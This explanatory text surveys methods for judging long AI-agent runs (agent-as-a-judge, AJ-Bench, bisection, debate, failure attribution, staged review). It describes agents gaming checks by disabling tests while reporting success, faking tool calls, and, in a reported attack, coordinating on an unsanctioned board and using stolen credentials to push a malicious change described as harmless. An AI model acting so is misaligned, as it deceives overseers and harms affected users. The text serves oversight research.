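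The ICML keynote abstract *From Scores to Process Evidence* describes a similar approach. Experts first define success criteria and milestones, and models then prepare a narrative and linked evidence for the reviewer. One open question the speaker lists is where helping a reviewer becomes replacing one. A reviewer who reads only the steps a model has selected has already let the model make much of the judgment.

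### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Investigators had to rely on this kind of help to study the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the more than 70,000 messages and files mentioned earlier to about 1,200 agents sharing an unsanctioned message board. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long.

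GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Its agents, which often managed several layers of sub-agents, looked for patterns and picked out short passages for the investigators to read. This was in effect a large summary tree, and even its output ran to more than a thousand pages. The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them to follow events across transcripts. They also picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that posted them. From this they concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

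METR gives three reasons for caution about the AI-assisted reading:

1. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that there are other errors it hasn't found.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as harmless. The first analysis didn't clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent even suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.
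3. The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They found no case of it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

The second problem is serious for any judge that works from summaries, because a summary can mention the right event and link to the right step but describe it so mildly that nobody opens the link. The record itself can also mislead a summarizer. METR estimates that agents faked tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts, although the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot.

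METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that no one could have read everything by hand in the time available. The message counts came from the message board's own data, so they are probably more reliable than the accounts of what the agents were thinking, for which GPT-5.6 Sol chose and summarized many of the examples.

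## Judges that search the record and inspect the environment

A judge that can open the log can look up the steps that matter and read them in their original wording instead of relying on a summary. It can also compare those steps with the files the agent left behind. Researchers call a judge that gathers its own evidence this way an agent-as-a-judge.

### The judging loop

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe such a judge as a loop. The judge starts with some evidence e₀, such as the task, the grading criteria and the agent's closing report. In each round t it chooses a check c_t, carries it out, and adds the result o_t to its evidence. After T rounds it stops and turns the evidence into a verdict ŷ:

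c_t ∼ π(· | e_t), o_t = Ω(c_t), e_{t+1} = u(e_t, c_t, o_t), ŷ = g(e_T).

Here π is the judge's rule for choosing checks, Ω carries out a check, u updates the evidence, and g produces the verdict. The rule can have the judge follow a fixed list of checks, plan its checks after reading the task, or choose each check after seeing the previous result. Asking a model for five verdicts and taking the majority doesn't count as agent-as-a-judge, because none of the five is based on a new finding.

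For the build repair, the loop might go like this:

1. The judge searches the log for edits to test files and gets several matches, including step 37.
2. It opens steps 35 to 40 and sees that the agent disabled a failing test.
3. It searches for later edits to the same file and finds none, so the test is still disabled.
4. It restores the original test in a copy of the final files and runs the whole suite. The test fails.
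5. It rejects the claim that all tests pass and cites steps 37 and 200.

A judge that searches the record might read 15,000 tokens instead of 200,000. The same-view argument still applies, but the view is now everything the judge has collected. A judge that never looks for changes to the tests may do no better than one that reads only the closing report.

Deciding when to stop is harder when the judge has found no fault. Suppose that 30% of runs contain a fault and that each check finds it half the time. After three checks that find nothing, the probability of a fault is 0.3 × 0.5³ / (0.3 × 0.5³ + 0.7), or about 5%. This assumes that the checks miss faults independently, but three searches for different spellings of "skip" will all miss a test that the agent deleted. The judge therefore learns more from checks that work in different ways.

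### The original proposal

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea together with DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Many requirements depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent can't plot a model's results before it has loaded the data. Three coding agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempted every task. Three people then graded each requirement separately and debated their differences until they agreed.

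The judge originally had eight modules. Zhuge and colleagues kept five of them:

- "graph" maps the project's files and how they depend on each other;
- "locate" finds the files that a requirement refers to;
- "read" opens files in 33 formats, including images and video;
- "retrieve" pulls relevant passages from the log of the run;
- "ask" decides whether the agent has met the requirement.

They dropped the planning module because it was unstable, and the code search module because the projects had only a few hundred lines of code. The memory module, which stored the judge's earlier verdicts, made the judge worse because one wrong verdict led to others. On the agent OpenHands, "ask" alone agreed with the human consensus on 65% of requirements. Adding "graph" raised this to 76%, "read" to 82% and "locate" to 90%.

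The table below shows agreement with the consensus. The last row is what a judge would get by answering "not met" every time.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, without the log | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Plain model, with the log | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agent-as-a-judge, without the log | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Agent-as-a-judge, with the log | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| One human, on average | 89% | 85% | 86% |
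| Always "not met" | 78% | 55% | 57% |

The agent-as-a-judge did about as well as a single human grader, even though the human graders' own judgments helped form the consensus. Access to the log made little difference, probably because most requirements concern files the judge could open anyway. The plain model judge did worse on MetaGPT when it had the log, and fell below the bottom row.

The humans took 86.5 hours to grade everything, which Zhuge and colleagues price at $1,297.50, or $15 an hour. The agent-as-a-judge took about two hours and cost $30.58. A plain model judge finished in 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $29.63, because it didn't select what to read. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the projects were tiny and the best agents completed only one task in full.

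### AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges of this kind on more varied work. It has 155 tasks and 516 runs in three areas. In search, agents answer research questions with links to their sources. In data systems, they reorganize files or change records in a Postgres database. In graphical interfaces, they edit PowerPoint, Word and Excel documents.

For data systems and graphical interfaces, a program starts from the task's original setup and replays the agent's recorded actions in order until it reaches the final state. The judge can then inspect that environment by opening files, querying the database or clicking through the document. Each graphical run gets its own cloud machine. For search tasks, the judge browses the live web instead.

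People labeled most of the search answers, and a majority vote of six models labeled the rest. The data tasks came with scripts that check the result, and the researchers corrected the scripts' labels by hand where necessary. They also inspected every graphical run. Successful runs are usually shorter than failed ones, so the researchers picked some long successes and short failures to stop judges from using length as a clue.

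Shi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the runs the judge passed that had succeeded. Recall, R, is the share of successful runs that the judge passed. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. With tools, GPT-5-mini's average F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.72, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.64 to 0.77.

Each cell gives the result without tools, then with tools. The last two columns are DeepSeek's error rates. In search, these rates apply to individual items in an answer.

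| Group (runs) | GPT-5-mini, F1 | DeepSeek, F1 | Failures passed | Successes failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search (27) | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 44% / 41% | 30% / 17% |
| Deep search (156) | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.82 | 21% / 36% | 49% / 17% |
| Files (129) | 0.60 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.73 | 50% / 49% | 30% / 9% |
| Postgres (100) | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 70% / 57% | 11% / 6% |
| PowerPoint (42) | 0.45 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.83 | 11% / 11% | 54% / 21% |
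| Word (24) | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 39% / 28% | 25% / 17% |
| Excel (38) | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 33% / 19% | 28% / 21% |

A score of 0.72 is modest. The published error rates imply that 45–50% of the runs outside search were successes, so a judge that passed every one of those runs would score between 0.62 and 0.67. On files and Postgres, GPT-5-mini with tools is only slightly better than that. The overall average also gives the 24 Word runs as much weight as the 156 deep-search runs, and GPT-5-mini's largest gains came in the three small graphical groups.

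DeepSeek's error rates show that tools mainly helped it recognize good work. With tools, it rejected far fewer successes in most groups, but it still passed about half of the failed file runs and 57% of the failed Postgres runs. In deep search, it accepted more wrong items with tools than without. These figures matter more than F1 for catching disabled tests, because F1 doesn't count the failures that a judge correctly rejects.

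Tools also helped four models besides the two main ones, improving their scores in 11 of 12 comparisons across three of the groups. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on files. But a model that reads the record better can make up for having no tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.75 without them, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. All of these models are now well behind the best ones, so the gain from tools may be larger or smaller today.

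### How much interaction, and what kind of information

Shi and colleagues also varied the number of turns DeepSeek could take before giving a verdict. Its scores rose with the limit in every group they tested, and the first few extra turns helped most. Scores rose more on Word and PowerPoint tasks than on the others, perhaps because a judge has to click through a document to see all of it.

Shi and colleagues then varied how the judge saw the graphical environment, giving it a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text listing of the elements on the screen and their positions), or both. Screenshots alone worked best for Word, and the combination worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as both. Extra information doesn't always help, and they suspect that redundant input distracts the judge. But the groups are small. Each Word run accounts for about four percentage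 points of accuracy, so a few different verdicts could change the order.

More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores. GPT-5-mini scored 0.72 with low reasoning effort, 0.76 with medium and 0.74 with high. DeepSeek scored 0.77 whether or not it reasoned before acting. The software around the judge mattered more in some groups. Moving GPT-5-mini to a different agent framework lowered its score on wide search to 0.51, below the 0.61 it got with no tools.

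In one of their examples, a judge uses both the record and the environment to check whether an agent moved a picture to the right side of a slide. The judge opened the last recorded step, clicked the picture in the live document, and read its horizontal position, 930. It then opened step 1, where the position was 364, and step 3, where the agent had dragged the picture. The judge needed the record to tell that the agent had moved the picture, because the final document showed only where it ended up.

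Most of the errors came after the judge had obtained its evidence. When DeepSeek judged without extra reasoning, at least three quarters of its errors in each group were misreadings of a tool's output or wrong conclusions from correct evidence. In one file task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found all seven leftover copies, considered the correct reading of the instruction, and then passed the run because the agent's reading was "defensible".

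Some errors classed as misreadings are failures to look in the right place. In one case, an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network but made an unrelated edit instead. The judge read the whole file but spent most of its effort analyzing that edit and never checked the layer with the wrong dimensions. The agent's own account of its work can misdirect a judge's search in the same way.

### Judging answers with citations

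A developer who knows what a good answer needs can write the checks in advance. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) does this for 130 web research tasks, such as finding several pieces of furniture within a budget. Each task has its own judging script, which divides the requirements into a tree with 50 nodes on average and up to 603. A model extracts names, prices and links from the answer. In a separate call, a model opens each cited page and decides whether it supports the claim. An answer that fails an essential requirement fails that whole branch of the tree, while other requirements earn partial credit.

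A human evaluator repeated 720 of these checks and disagreed with the judge on 35. On review, 27 of the disagreements turned out to be the human's mistakes, and one came from sources that contradicted each other. The other seven were the judge's errors, which gives it an accuracy of 99%. In four of those seven, the evidence was in a collapsed part of a web page that the judge's tools hadn't opened.

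This accuracy is per check, and a task has 34 basic checks on average. If errors were independent, about 28% of answers would contain at least one wrong check. The person who reviewed the disagreements was also an experienced developer of these judges, and nobody reviewed the cases where the human and the judge might have made the same mistake.

AJ-Bench took most of its search tasks from *Mind2Web 2*, but its general-purpose judges made many more errors on them than *Mind2Web 2*'s scripted judges did. The two studies used different answers and labels, but much of the difference probably comes from the scripts. Creating *Mind2Web 2*'s tasks and scripts took at least 1,000 hours of human work, or nearly eight hours per task. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark that many people use, but not for a task that an agent attempts once.

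The scripts also judge only the final answer and its sources, not how the agent found them.

### Environments that can't be rebuilt

Replay works only if the same actions lead to the same state. Shi and colleagues removed tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows and search tasks about prices or ratings that change quickly, so their results are little evidence of how well such tasks can be judged. Replaying other actions would be harmful. For example, resending an email would bother the recipient twice.

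The developer can avoid many of these problems by saving a copy of the environment when the agent stops. Saving the starting state too lets the judge see what the agent deleted. For outside services, the saved responses may be all the judge can get. If replay is the only option, the program can compare each new output with the recorded one. If any output differs, the judge should not treat the rebuilt state as the agent's.

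A judge can also change what it is inspecting. The judge of the slide task clicked on the picture, and an accidental drag would have moved it. Read-only tools prevent this. A judge that has to click or run programs can use a fresh copy for each check.

### Knowing what to look for

A search only returns what matches the query. If the judge searches for "skip", it won't find a test that the agent excluded through a configuration file. The judge might notice that edit by chance if it read the whole record, but to find it by searching, it has to think of looking for configuration changes.

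A judge can partly solve this by starting with checks that don't require it to guess what went wrong. Comparing the files before and after the build repair shows every change that remains, however the agent made it. Searching for all commands that write or delete something covers more than searching for the names of particular faults. Raj and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest that telling a judge to look at evidence it hasn't yet examined also helps. The judge may still see the problem and not recognize it, as the neural network example shows.

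A judge can also find the right passage and misunderstand what it proves. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that turns a task into yes-or-no questions and searches the agent's log for each answer. It splits the log into 300-token chunks and has a model summarize each one. The judge uses the summaries only to find relevant chunks, then takes its evidence from the original text. If the evidence looks too weak, it widens the search. The judge sometimes counted a passage in which the agent planned an action as proof that the agent had carried it out. In another case it trusted the agent's log and passed a wrong answer.

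The published results for this judge are weak. On 38 coding tasks, it agreed with the human verdicts 73.7% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model that saw only the final output. But 28 of the 38 runs had succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would also have scored 73.7%. On 42 general research tasks, agreement rose from 57.1% to 61.9%, a difference of two runs.

### The judge's own run

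A judge that makes many checks produces a long record of its own. Fifty checks that return 2,000 tokens each add up to 100,000 tokens, half the length of the build repair run. The judge may then overlook its early findings or need a summary of them. In AJ-Bench's search tasks, the judge's model summarized long web pages before the judge used them, which loses information in the way that searching was supposed to avoid.

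The judge's verdicts also need to be checked. In one AJ-Bench run, an agent was supposed to find a paper and rename it but never renamed anything. The judge confirmed that the required file didn't exist and wrote that the agent hadn't created it, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues think either the judge ran out of tokens before giving its final verdict or the software extracted the wrong part of its output.

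Giving each question to a fresh copy of the judge is safer. Each copy returns an answer, the step numbers and a short quotation. A program can then confirm that the quotation occurs in the log and combine the answers by a fixed rule, much as the trees in *Mind2Web 2* do. Using separate copies also prevents an early mistake from influencing later checks, the problem that Zhuge and colleagues had with their memory module. However, separate copies can't connect their findings, so one copy needs a question that links different steps, such as "Did the agent restore every test it disabled?"

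### What the final environment doesn't show

An agent can undo an action before it stops. For example, it might make a customer's private records public for an hour and then restore the setting. The final state is fine, but the customer may already have been harmed.

The log usually shows violations that the agent later reversed, so a judge should be able to search it as well as inspect the end state. If the log is unclear, the developer can stop the replay at a suspicious step and let the judge inspect the environment at that point. AJ-Bench doesn't show how well judges would detect these violations. Its judges could open individual steps in the graphical tasks, but the labels for both kinds of replayed run mostly depend on the final result, so a judge gains little by noticing a reversed violation.

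Neither the log nor the environment can show how an agent would behave in a situation that never came up. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared three judges of characters in a simulated family, using 32 criteria such as how a character handles conflict. One judge read the stored record once, and another could search it and reread events. The third joined the simulation as a family member and created situations to test the characters. All three used GPT-5.4-mini.

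| Judge | Criteria it could decide | Agreement with humans | Failures it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record once | 56% | 33% | 8% |
| Searched the record | 54% | 40% | 32% |
| Joined the simulation | 92% | 70% | 60% |

When the judge searched the record instead of reading it once, it found four times as many failures but recognized fewer of the good results (51% against 64%). Searching didn't let it decide more of the criteria, because the record often contained no relevant event. This doesn't matter to a developer grading one finished run, since the agent can't have mishandled a situation that never arose, but it does matter when the developer wants to know whether the agent can be trusted with the next job.

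### Search, a summary or the whole record

Search is usually better than a summary when the question names something specific that leaves a trace, such as an edit to a test, a payment or an exact figure. The judge sees the original text, and nobody has to guess beforehand which details it will need. A summary is more useful for getting an overview of an unfamiliar run. The two work well together if the judge uses the summary to decide where to look and then reads the original steps. But if the summary never mentions tests, the judge may not read step 37, so some searches should cover the full log regardless of the summary.

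Reading the whole record is better than searching it when the run is short enough for the judge to read reliably. It may also be better for questions about an overall pattern, such as whether the agent gradually drifted from the user's request, because no single search term would find the relevant steps. It is also hard to show by searching that something never happened, unless a program can list every action of that kind.

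The choice also depends on the judge model, as Lù et al.'s experiment showed. You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks, mostly measuring which answers people prefer, and also found uneven gains. Preference benchmarks rarely require the judge to find missing evidence, so tools help less on them.

For the build repair, a sensible judge would first compare the files and rerun the original tests, then search the log for the reason for each suspicious change. If those checks found nothing, reading the full log in sections of perhaps 20,000 tokens could still catch a fault that nobody had thought to search for.

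## The cost of rereading and replaying a run

Reading the log of the build repair once takes 200,000 tokens. A judge that grades each step separately, or checks a summary against the log, reads some of the text more than once. The total number of tokens depends heavily on how the developer organizes the reading.

### Counting tokens

A judge that reads a run of N steps with L tokens each takes in N·L tokens. If it grades every step together with all the steps before it, it reads step 1 of the build repair 200 times, step 2 199 times, and so on. The total is

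L·(1 + 2 + … + N) = L·N(N + 1)/2,

or 20.1 million tokens, about 100 times as much as a single reading. Giving the judge each step with a running summary of S tokens instead takes N·(L + S) tokens, or 600,000 with a 2,000-token summary. Bisection, explained below, halves the part of the run that could contain the fault with every check, so it needs about log₂N checks.

| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps |
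|---|---|---|
| One full reading | 200,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens |
| Each step with everything before it | 20.1 million tokens | 80.2 million tokens |
| Each step with a 2,000-token summary | 600,000 tokens | 1.2 million tokens |
| Bisection | 8 checks | 9 checks |

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, reading a full run once costs 40 cents, and grading every step of the run with its full history costs $40.20. For 10,000 training runs, the totals are $4,000 and $402,000.

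The 600,000 tokens for the running summary don't include the tokens the model writes. If it rewrites the full 2,000-token summary after every step, it produces 400,000 tokens of output. Providers usually charge several times as much for output as for input. At five times the price, the method costs as much as reading 2.6 million tokens. Having the model write only the changes to the summary would avoid most of the output cost.

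Grading all the steps in one request, as OSWorld-Pro's judge does, takes only one full reading of the record, but it can't start until the run is over.

### What caching changes

With prompt caching, when a request starts with the same text as an earlier one, a provider can reuse the model's stored computations for that text and charge less for it. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. When the judge grades each step with its full history, only 200,000 of the 20.1 million tokens are new, so the cost falls to that of 200,000 + 0.1 × 19.9 million = 2.19 million tokens at full price. This is less than the running summary costs at the same prices.

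The discount covers only text that is identical from the start of the request, so the developer has to put the instructions and the log first and the question about the current step last. A running summary benefits much less because it changes after every step, and everything that follows it then counts as new text.

Caching doesn't make the record easier to judge. At step 200 the judge still has 200,000 tokens in its context, and it can overlook step 37 as easily as it could without caching. Because caching makes longer records affordable, a developer may use records that are too long for the judge to read reliably.

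### What replay costs

Replaying recorded actions requires no model calls, so it mostly uses machine time. If resetting the environment takes a minute and each step takes 15 seconds, replaying the build repair takes 51 minutes. If a run needs its own machine, as AJ-Bench's graphical runs do, replaying it also adds the cost of renting one. Few measurements of replay times and rental costs have been published, so a developer should time a few replays before planning thousands.

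If outside services might change after the run, the developer also has to record their responses during the run and feed them back during the replay. Saving a snapshot of the environment after every step lets the developer return to any step without repeating the earlier ones, but it takes up storage.

Replay can work on a large scale. *VERSE* (2026) replayed 3,868 altered copies of 297 successful runs, with one faulty step in each copy. The fault caused 1,382 of the copies to fail.

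Finding out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently takes much more compute. The recorded actions may no longer make sense after the change, so the policy has to generate new ones. Continuing the build repair once from every step would take 19,900 new steps, about as many as 100 full runs. Running eight continuations from each step to estimate how often that step leads to success would take about as many steps as 800 full runs.

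### Bisection

Suppose the developer knows that a test ran at the start of the build repair and doesn't run at the end. To find the step that disabled it, a program checks the state after step 100. The test is already off, so the program checks step 50, where it is also off, and then step 25, where it still runs. The program then checks steps 37, 31, 34, 35 and 36. The test still runs after step 36 but is off after step 37, so step 37 disabled it. Programmers use the same method to search a project's history for the change that introduced a bug.

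With saved snapshots, these eight checks take little time and don't require a model to read anything. Without them, restarting from the beginning for each check means replaying 348 steps in total, which is more than the whole run, so it would be better to replay the run once and save snapshots along the way.

This search only works reliably if the fault persists once it is introduced. If the agent disabled the test at step 37, restored it at step 80 and disabled it again at step 150, the check at step 100 would find nothing wrong, and the search would end at step 150 and miss the change at step 37. If the agent had restored the test before the end, the first and last states would both look fine and there would be no reason to search.

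The checks also have to be very accurate, because one wrong answer sends the search to the wrong part of the run. If a model answers each check correctly 90% of the time, all eight answers are right in only 43% of searches. Asking the model three times per check and taking the majority answer raises this to 80%, but only if the errors are independent, and it triples the number of model calls.

### Settling a dispute with a weak judge

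Bisection can also help a weak judge decide between two stronger parties. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, considered a client that has several servers run a program it can't run itself. Their method gives the client the correct result as long as at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one. This is known as refereed delegation of computation. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes how it works with two servers:

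1. Each server runs the program and sends the referee a hash of the final state. A hash is a short fingerprint that is practically certain to differ if the states differ. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. If they don't match, the referee compares the servers' hashes for the state halfway through. If these match, the disagreement arose in the second half, and otherwise in the first.
3. The referee keeps halving until it finds a single step before which the servers agree and after which they disagree.
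4. The referee carries out that one step and sees which server was right.

A program with a billion steps needs about 30 rounds. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), protocols of this kind are simpler and much more efficient than those for checking a single untrusted server, and one is in commercial use.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends the idea to tasks in which some steps need human judgment. Debater A claims that a computation gives a certain answer, and debater B disputes it. In one version, A states what the computation's state was at the midpoint, and B picks the half that contains the error. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left for the judge to check. In another version, A provides the full transcript, B points to a wrong step, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier text it depends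 on.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs to do little more work than the task requires, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

An agent run already has a transcript, so B can point to the relevant step. If A claims that the agent repaired the build without disabling any tests, B points to step 37, and the judge may need to read only about 1,000 tokens.

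People don't always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for uncertain judgments. In their example, A excludes a study from a review and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, raters examine the study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to the prediction. The number of ratings needed depends on K, which measures how much small changes in individual judgments can affect the final answer. With the constants in the published proof, even K = 1 requires almost 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The constants differ in their computer-checked proof, but the theorem describes how the required work grows and isn't a practical estimate of how many ratings to collect.

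### How agent runs differ from these computations

These methods need someone who can find the error and is willing to report it. In the build repair, that would probably be another model that reads the whole log, so the total amount of reading doesn't fall. In *Verde* (2025), which adapts refereed delegation to machine-learning programs, at least two servers have to run the program, so the total computation is at least twice that of running it once. These methods reduce the judge's work, which matters most when the judge is a person. But if the second model overlooks step 37, the judge won't learn about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also discuss the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw would take the honest one far too long to find. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with only one debater, which would remove the need for an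 opponent.

The parties must also be able to compare intermediate states. A program's state is everything in its memory, but an agent's state may include websites and databases that nobody saved. Two honest replays can also produce files that differ only in their timestamps, so their hashes won't match. *Verde* addressed a similar problem, in which honest servers got slightly different results on different hardware, with a library of operations that give identical results everywhere. For the build repair, it would be easier to compare only what matters, such as the list of tests that run.

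The hardest requirement to meet is a clear rule for deciding whether a step is wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people looked for the earliest decisive error in failed runs. Two people annotating the same run chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. People would probably agree more often in a debate, because judging one disputed step is easier than choosing among 156 steps. Still, a dispute is much easier to settle under a rule such as "don't disable tests" than under "work carefully".

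Some faults, such as forgetting to rerun the full test suite, don't belong to a single step, so B has no step to point to. B could instead dispute a claim about the whole run, such as "the agent ran the full suite after its last edit", and a program could check that claim against the log.

### Searching for the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for a model working alone to find an error. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 logs of failures by teams of agents. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their initial annotations.

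In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names the step with the error. In the step-by-step method, it goes through the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it reads the log, decides which half contains the error, and repeats this on that half until one step is left.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on the 58 longer logs, which come from Magentic-One. The hybrid method first reads the whole log to decide which agent was responsible, then goes through that agent's steps.

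| Method | Tokens per log | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% | 390,000 |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% | 502,000 |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% | 1.11 million |
| Hybrid | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% | 1.21 million |

A random guess would find the right step 4.2% of the time. Of the three basic methods, step-by-step found the right step most often, but it beat all-at-once by only about two logs. All-at-once came within five steps of the error most often, in 43% of logs, compared with 36% for binary search and 34% for step-by-step. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps may therefore get more from all-at-once, which is also the cheapest method. On the longest logs, with 93–130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

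Binary search used twice as many tokens as one reading because the model had to read each section before choosing which half of it to keep. For the build repair, reading 200,000 tokens, then 100,000, then 50,000 and so on would take about 400,000 tokens. The first choice is also about as hard as judging the whole run, and the model then loses access to the half it rejected. When it reaches steps 26–50, it no longer has the closing report that makes the disabled test a problem.

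The step-by-step method stops at the first step the model flags, so an early false alarm keeps it from reaching the real error. If the model wrongly flags 2% of good steps, the method has a 48% chance of reaching an error at step 37 and a 14% chance of reaching one at step 100.

### Results since 2025

Newer models find the decisive error more often, but reading methods that take more computation don't consistently help them. LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 of them. It found the exact step where the decisive error occurred in 17.0% of runs when it read the whole run at once, 15.5% with binary search and 13.0% when it read step by step. With 200 runs, these differences could easily be chance. If binary search halves a run about seven times, a 15.5% success rate means the model chose the correct half about 77%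 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, also measured the tokens used on the full LongRCA set, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Method | Tokens per run | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52,800 | 1.4% |
| Binary search | 130,400 | 0.0% |
| Step by step | 950,000 | 7.6% |
| CoLFA | 22,400 | 21.8% |

CoLFA uses a program to choose what the model reads. The program starts from the final result and works backwards, following instructions that agents gave each other and distinctive numbers or names that appear in several steps. It gives the model the selected steps, with repeated text removed and long outputs shortened, plus a brief overview of the whole run. CoLFA then calls the model once to identify the decisive error.

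Much of CoLFA's lead over the all-at-once method seems to come from its instructions to the model. When Luo and colleagues used the same instructions with the full text of every step, the model was right 17.9% of the time and used about 52,000 tokens. It was more than twice as accurate as the step-by-step method and used about one eighteenth of the tokens. These are raw token counts, so caching would make the difference in price smaller. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had earlier got 7.6% from the all-at-once method with a slightly older DeepSeek model, so the low score of 1.4% may be due more to the prompt or settings than to reading everything at once.

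The best method in *LongRCA Bench* also selects evidence before it decides. It summarizes segments of the run, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, then rereads those steps in the original along with the instructions that led to them. GPT-5.6 Sol found 30.0% of the errors this way. Methods that do well on Who&When don't always do well on longer runs. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, reports 29.1% on the Magentic-One logs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured only 2.8% for it on LongRCA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 14.0% on the smaller set with GPT-5.6 Sol.

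All of these runs were known failures, so the accuracy figures don't cover the harder case where a judge must also decide whether anything went wrong.

### Staged review

A developer with many runs can save money by reading only some of them in full. A cheap screen costs c₁ and checks every run. It flags a share p of them for a full reading, which costs c₂ per run, so the expected cost per run is

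c₁ + p·c₂.

Suppose the screen reads 10,000 tokens of each run, such as the closing report, the changed files and the list of commands, and a full reading takes 200,000. Staged review then uses fewer tokens than reading everything as long as the screen flags fewer than 95% of runs.

The screen also limits how many faults the review can find. Suppose 500 of 10,000 runs contain a fault, and a full reading catches 90% of the faulty runs it gets:

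| Review | Runs read in full | Tokens per run | Faulty runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading of every run | 10,000 | 200,000 | 50 |
| Screen flags 80% of faulty runs and 10% of good ones | 1,350 | 37,000 | 140 |
| Screen flags 95% of faulty runs and 40% of good ones | 4,275 | 95,500 | about 73 |

In the middle row, the screen fails to flag 100 faulty runs, so even a perfect full reading of the flagged runs would miss them. Whether a looser screen is worth the extra tokens depends on how much harm a missed fault does.

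For the build repair, a program that compares the test files is a better screen than a model that reads the closing report, and it uses no tokens. LiteTrajEval also keeps its costs down by having a program do much of the work.

Screening can also help within a run. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering the steps first raised one method's accuracy at finding the exact error by 8.1 points, to 50.0%. But the model can't choose the correct step if the filter has removed it. CoLFA keeps about half of the steps in LongRCA's multi-agent runs, and those steps include the decisive error in 78.9% of the runs.

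A developer should test the screen on natural errors as well as planted ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a classifier reading one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have broken the tie.

Once the screen is in use, the developer can send a random sample of unflagged runs for full reading. In the middle row of the table, sampling 2% of them adds only about 3,500 tokens per run on average. But only about two of the 173 sampled runs would be faulty, so the developer would have to collect samples for some time to get a good estimate of how many faulty runs the screen misses.

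People can review the verdicts that matter most in a third stage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends accepting automated labels for minor, temporary failures but requiring a named person's decision if a verdict would change a reported result or assign responsibility to an organization. If the full reading in the middle row wrongly fails 5% of the good runs it gets, it would send about 408 runs to people. At Who&When's 27 minutes per log, checking them all would take more than 180 hours, and probably longer for runs of 200 steps.

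## Turning judgments of a partial record into training rewards

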